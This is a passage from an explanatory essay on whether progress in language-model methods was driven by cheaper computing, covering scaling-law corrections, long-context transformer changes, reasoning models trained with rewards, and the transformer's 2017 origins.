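Much of the growth in computing since 2019 came from larger budgets. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the 10,000-fold increase, and developers got the rest by buying more chips and training for longer. They could have spent much more in 2019, but had little evidence that the extra spending would be worthwhile. In an essay that year, Sutton advised them to rely on computing, but he didn't say how much more capable a larger budget would make their systems.

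Researchers got that evidence by training larger models, which supports a third possibility, that they could find the methods only once computing was cheap. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small test. One example is the balance between network size and the amount of training text. OpenAI's researchers worked out a rule for it in 2020 but got it wrong, partly because they had tested it on small models. DeepMind's researchers corrected it in 2022. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model of how methods depend on computing power, in which better methods raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them.

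Researchers also developed some methods to solve problems that arise only in large systems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the original transformer needed so much memory for long texts that the chips would have sat nearly idle. A change in 2019 made long texts practical but lowered quality, and later changes restored most of what was lost. People working with short texts on small machines had no reason to look for these changes.

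In September 2024 OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before they answer, a software advance that depended on earlier growth in computing power. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way, although training compute barely grew during part of that time. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, so a model must already get some answers right before it can learn from the rewards. GPT-2 would have solved almost no hard problems, and the method became useful only after years of larger training runs had produced capable enough models.

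The transformer is the best evidence against the view that methods had to wait for computing. Its inventors trained their largest version on eight graphics chips in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2000 could have done this in less than a month, so the hardware of the time was fast enough to test the idea. But its owners would have had to give up the whole machine to try a single design, and researchers had tried a great many designs by 2017. Moravec's explanation, that progress comes from many people experimenting on machines they can afford, fits the history of language models better than a simple shortage of either ideas or speed. It doesn't show whether cheaper computing will also lead to a method for the open-ended work that AI still does badly.
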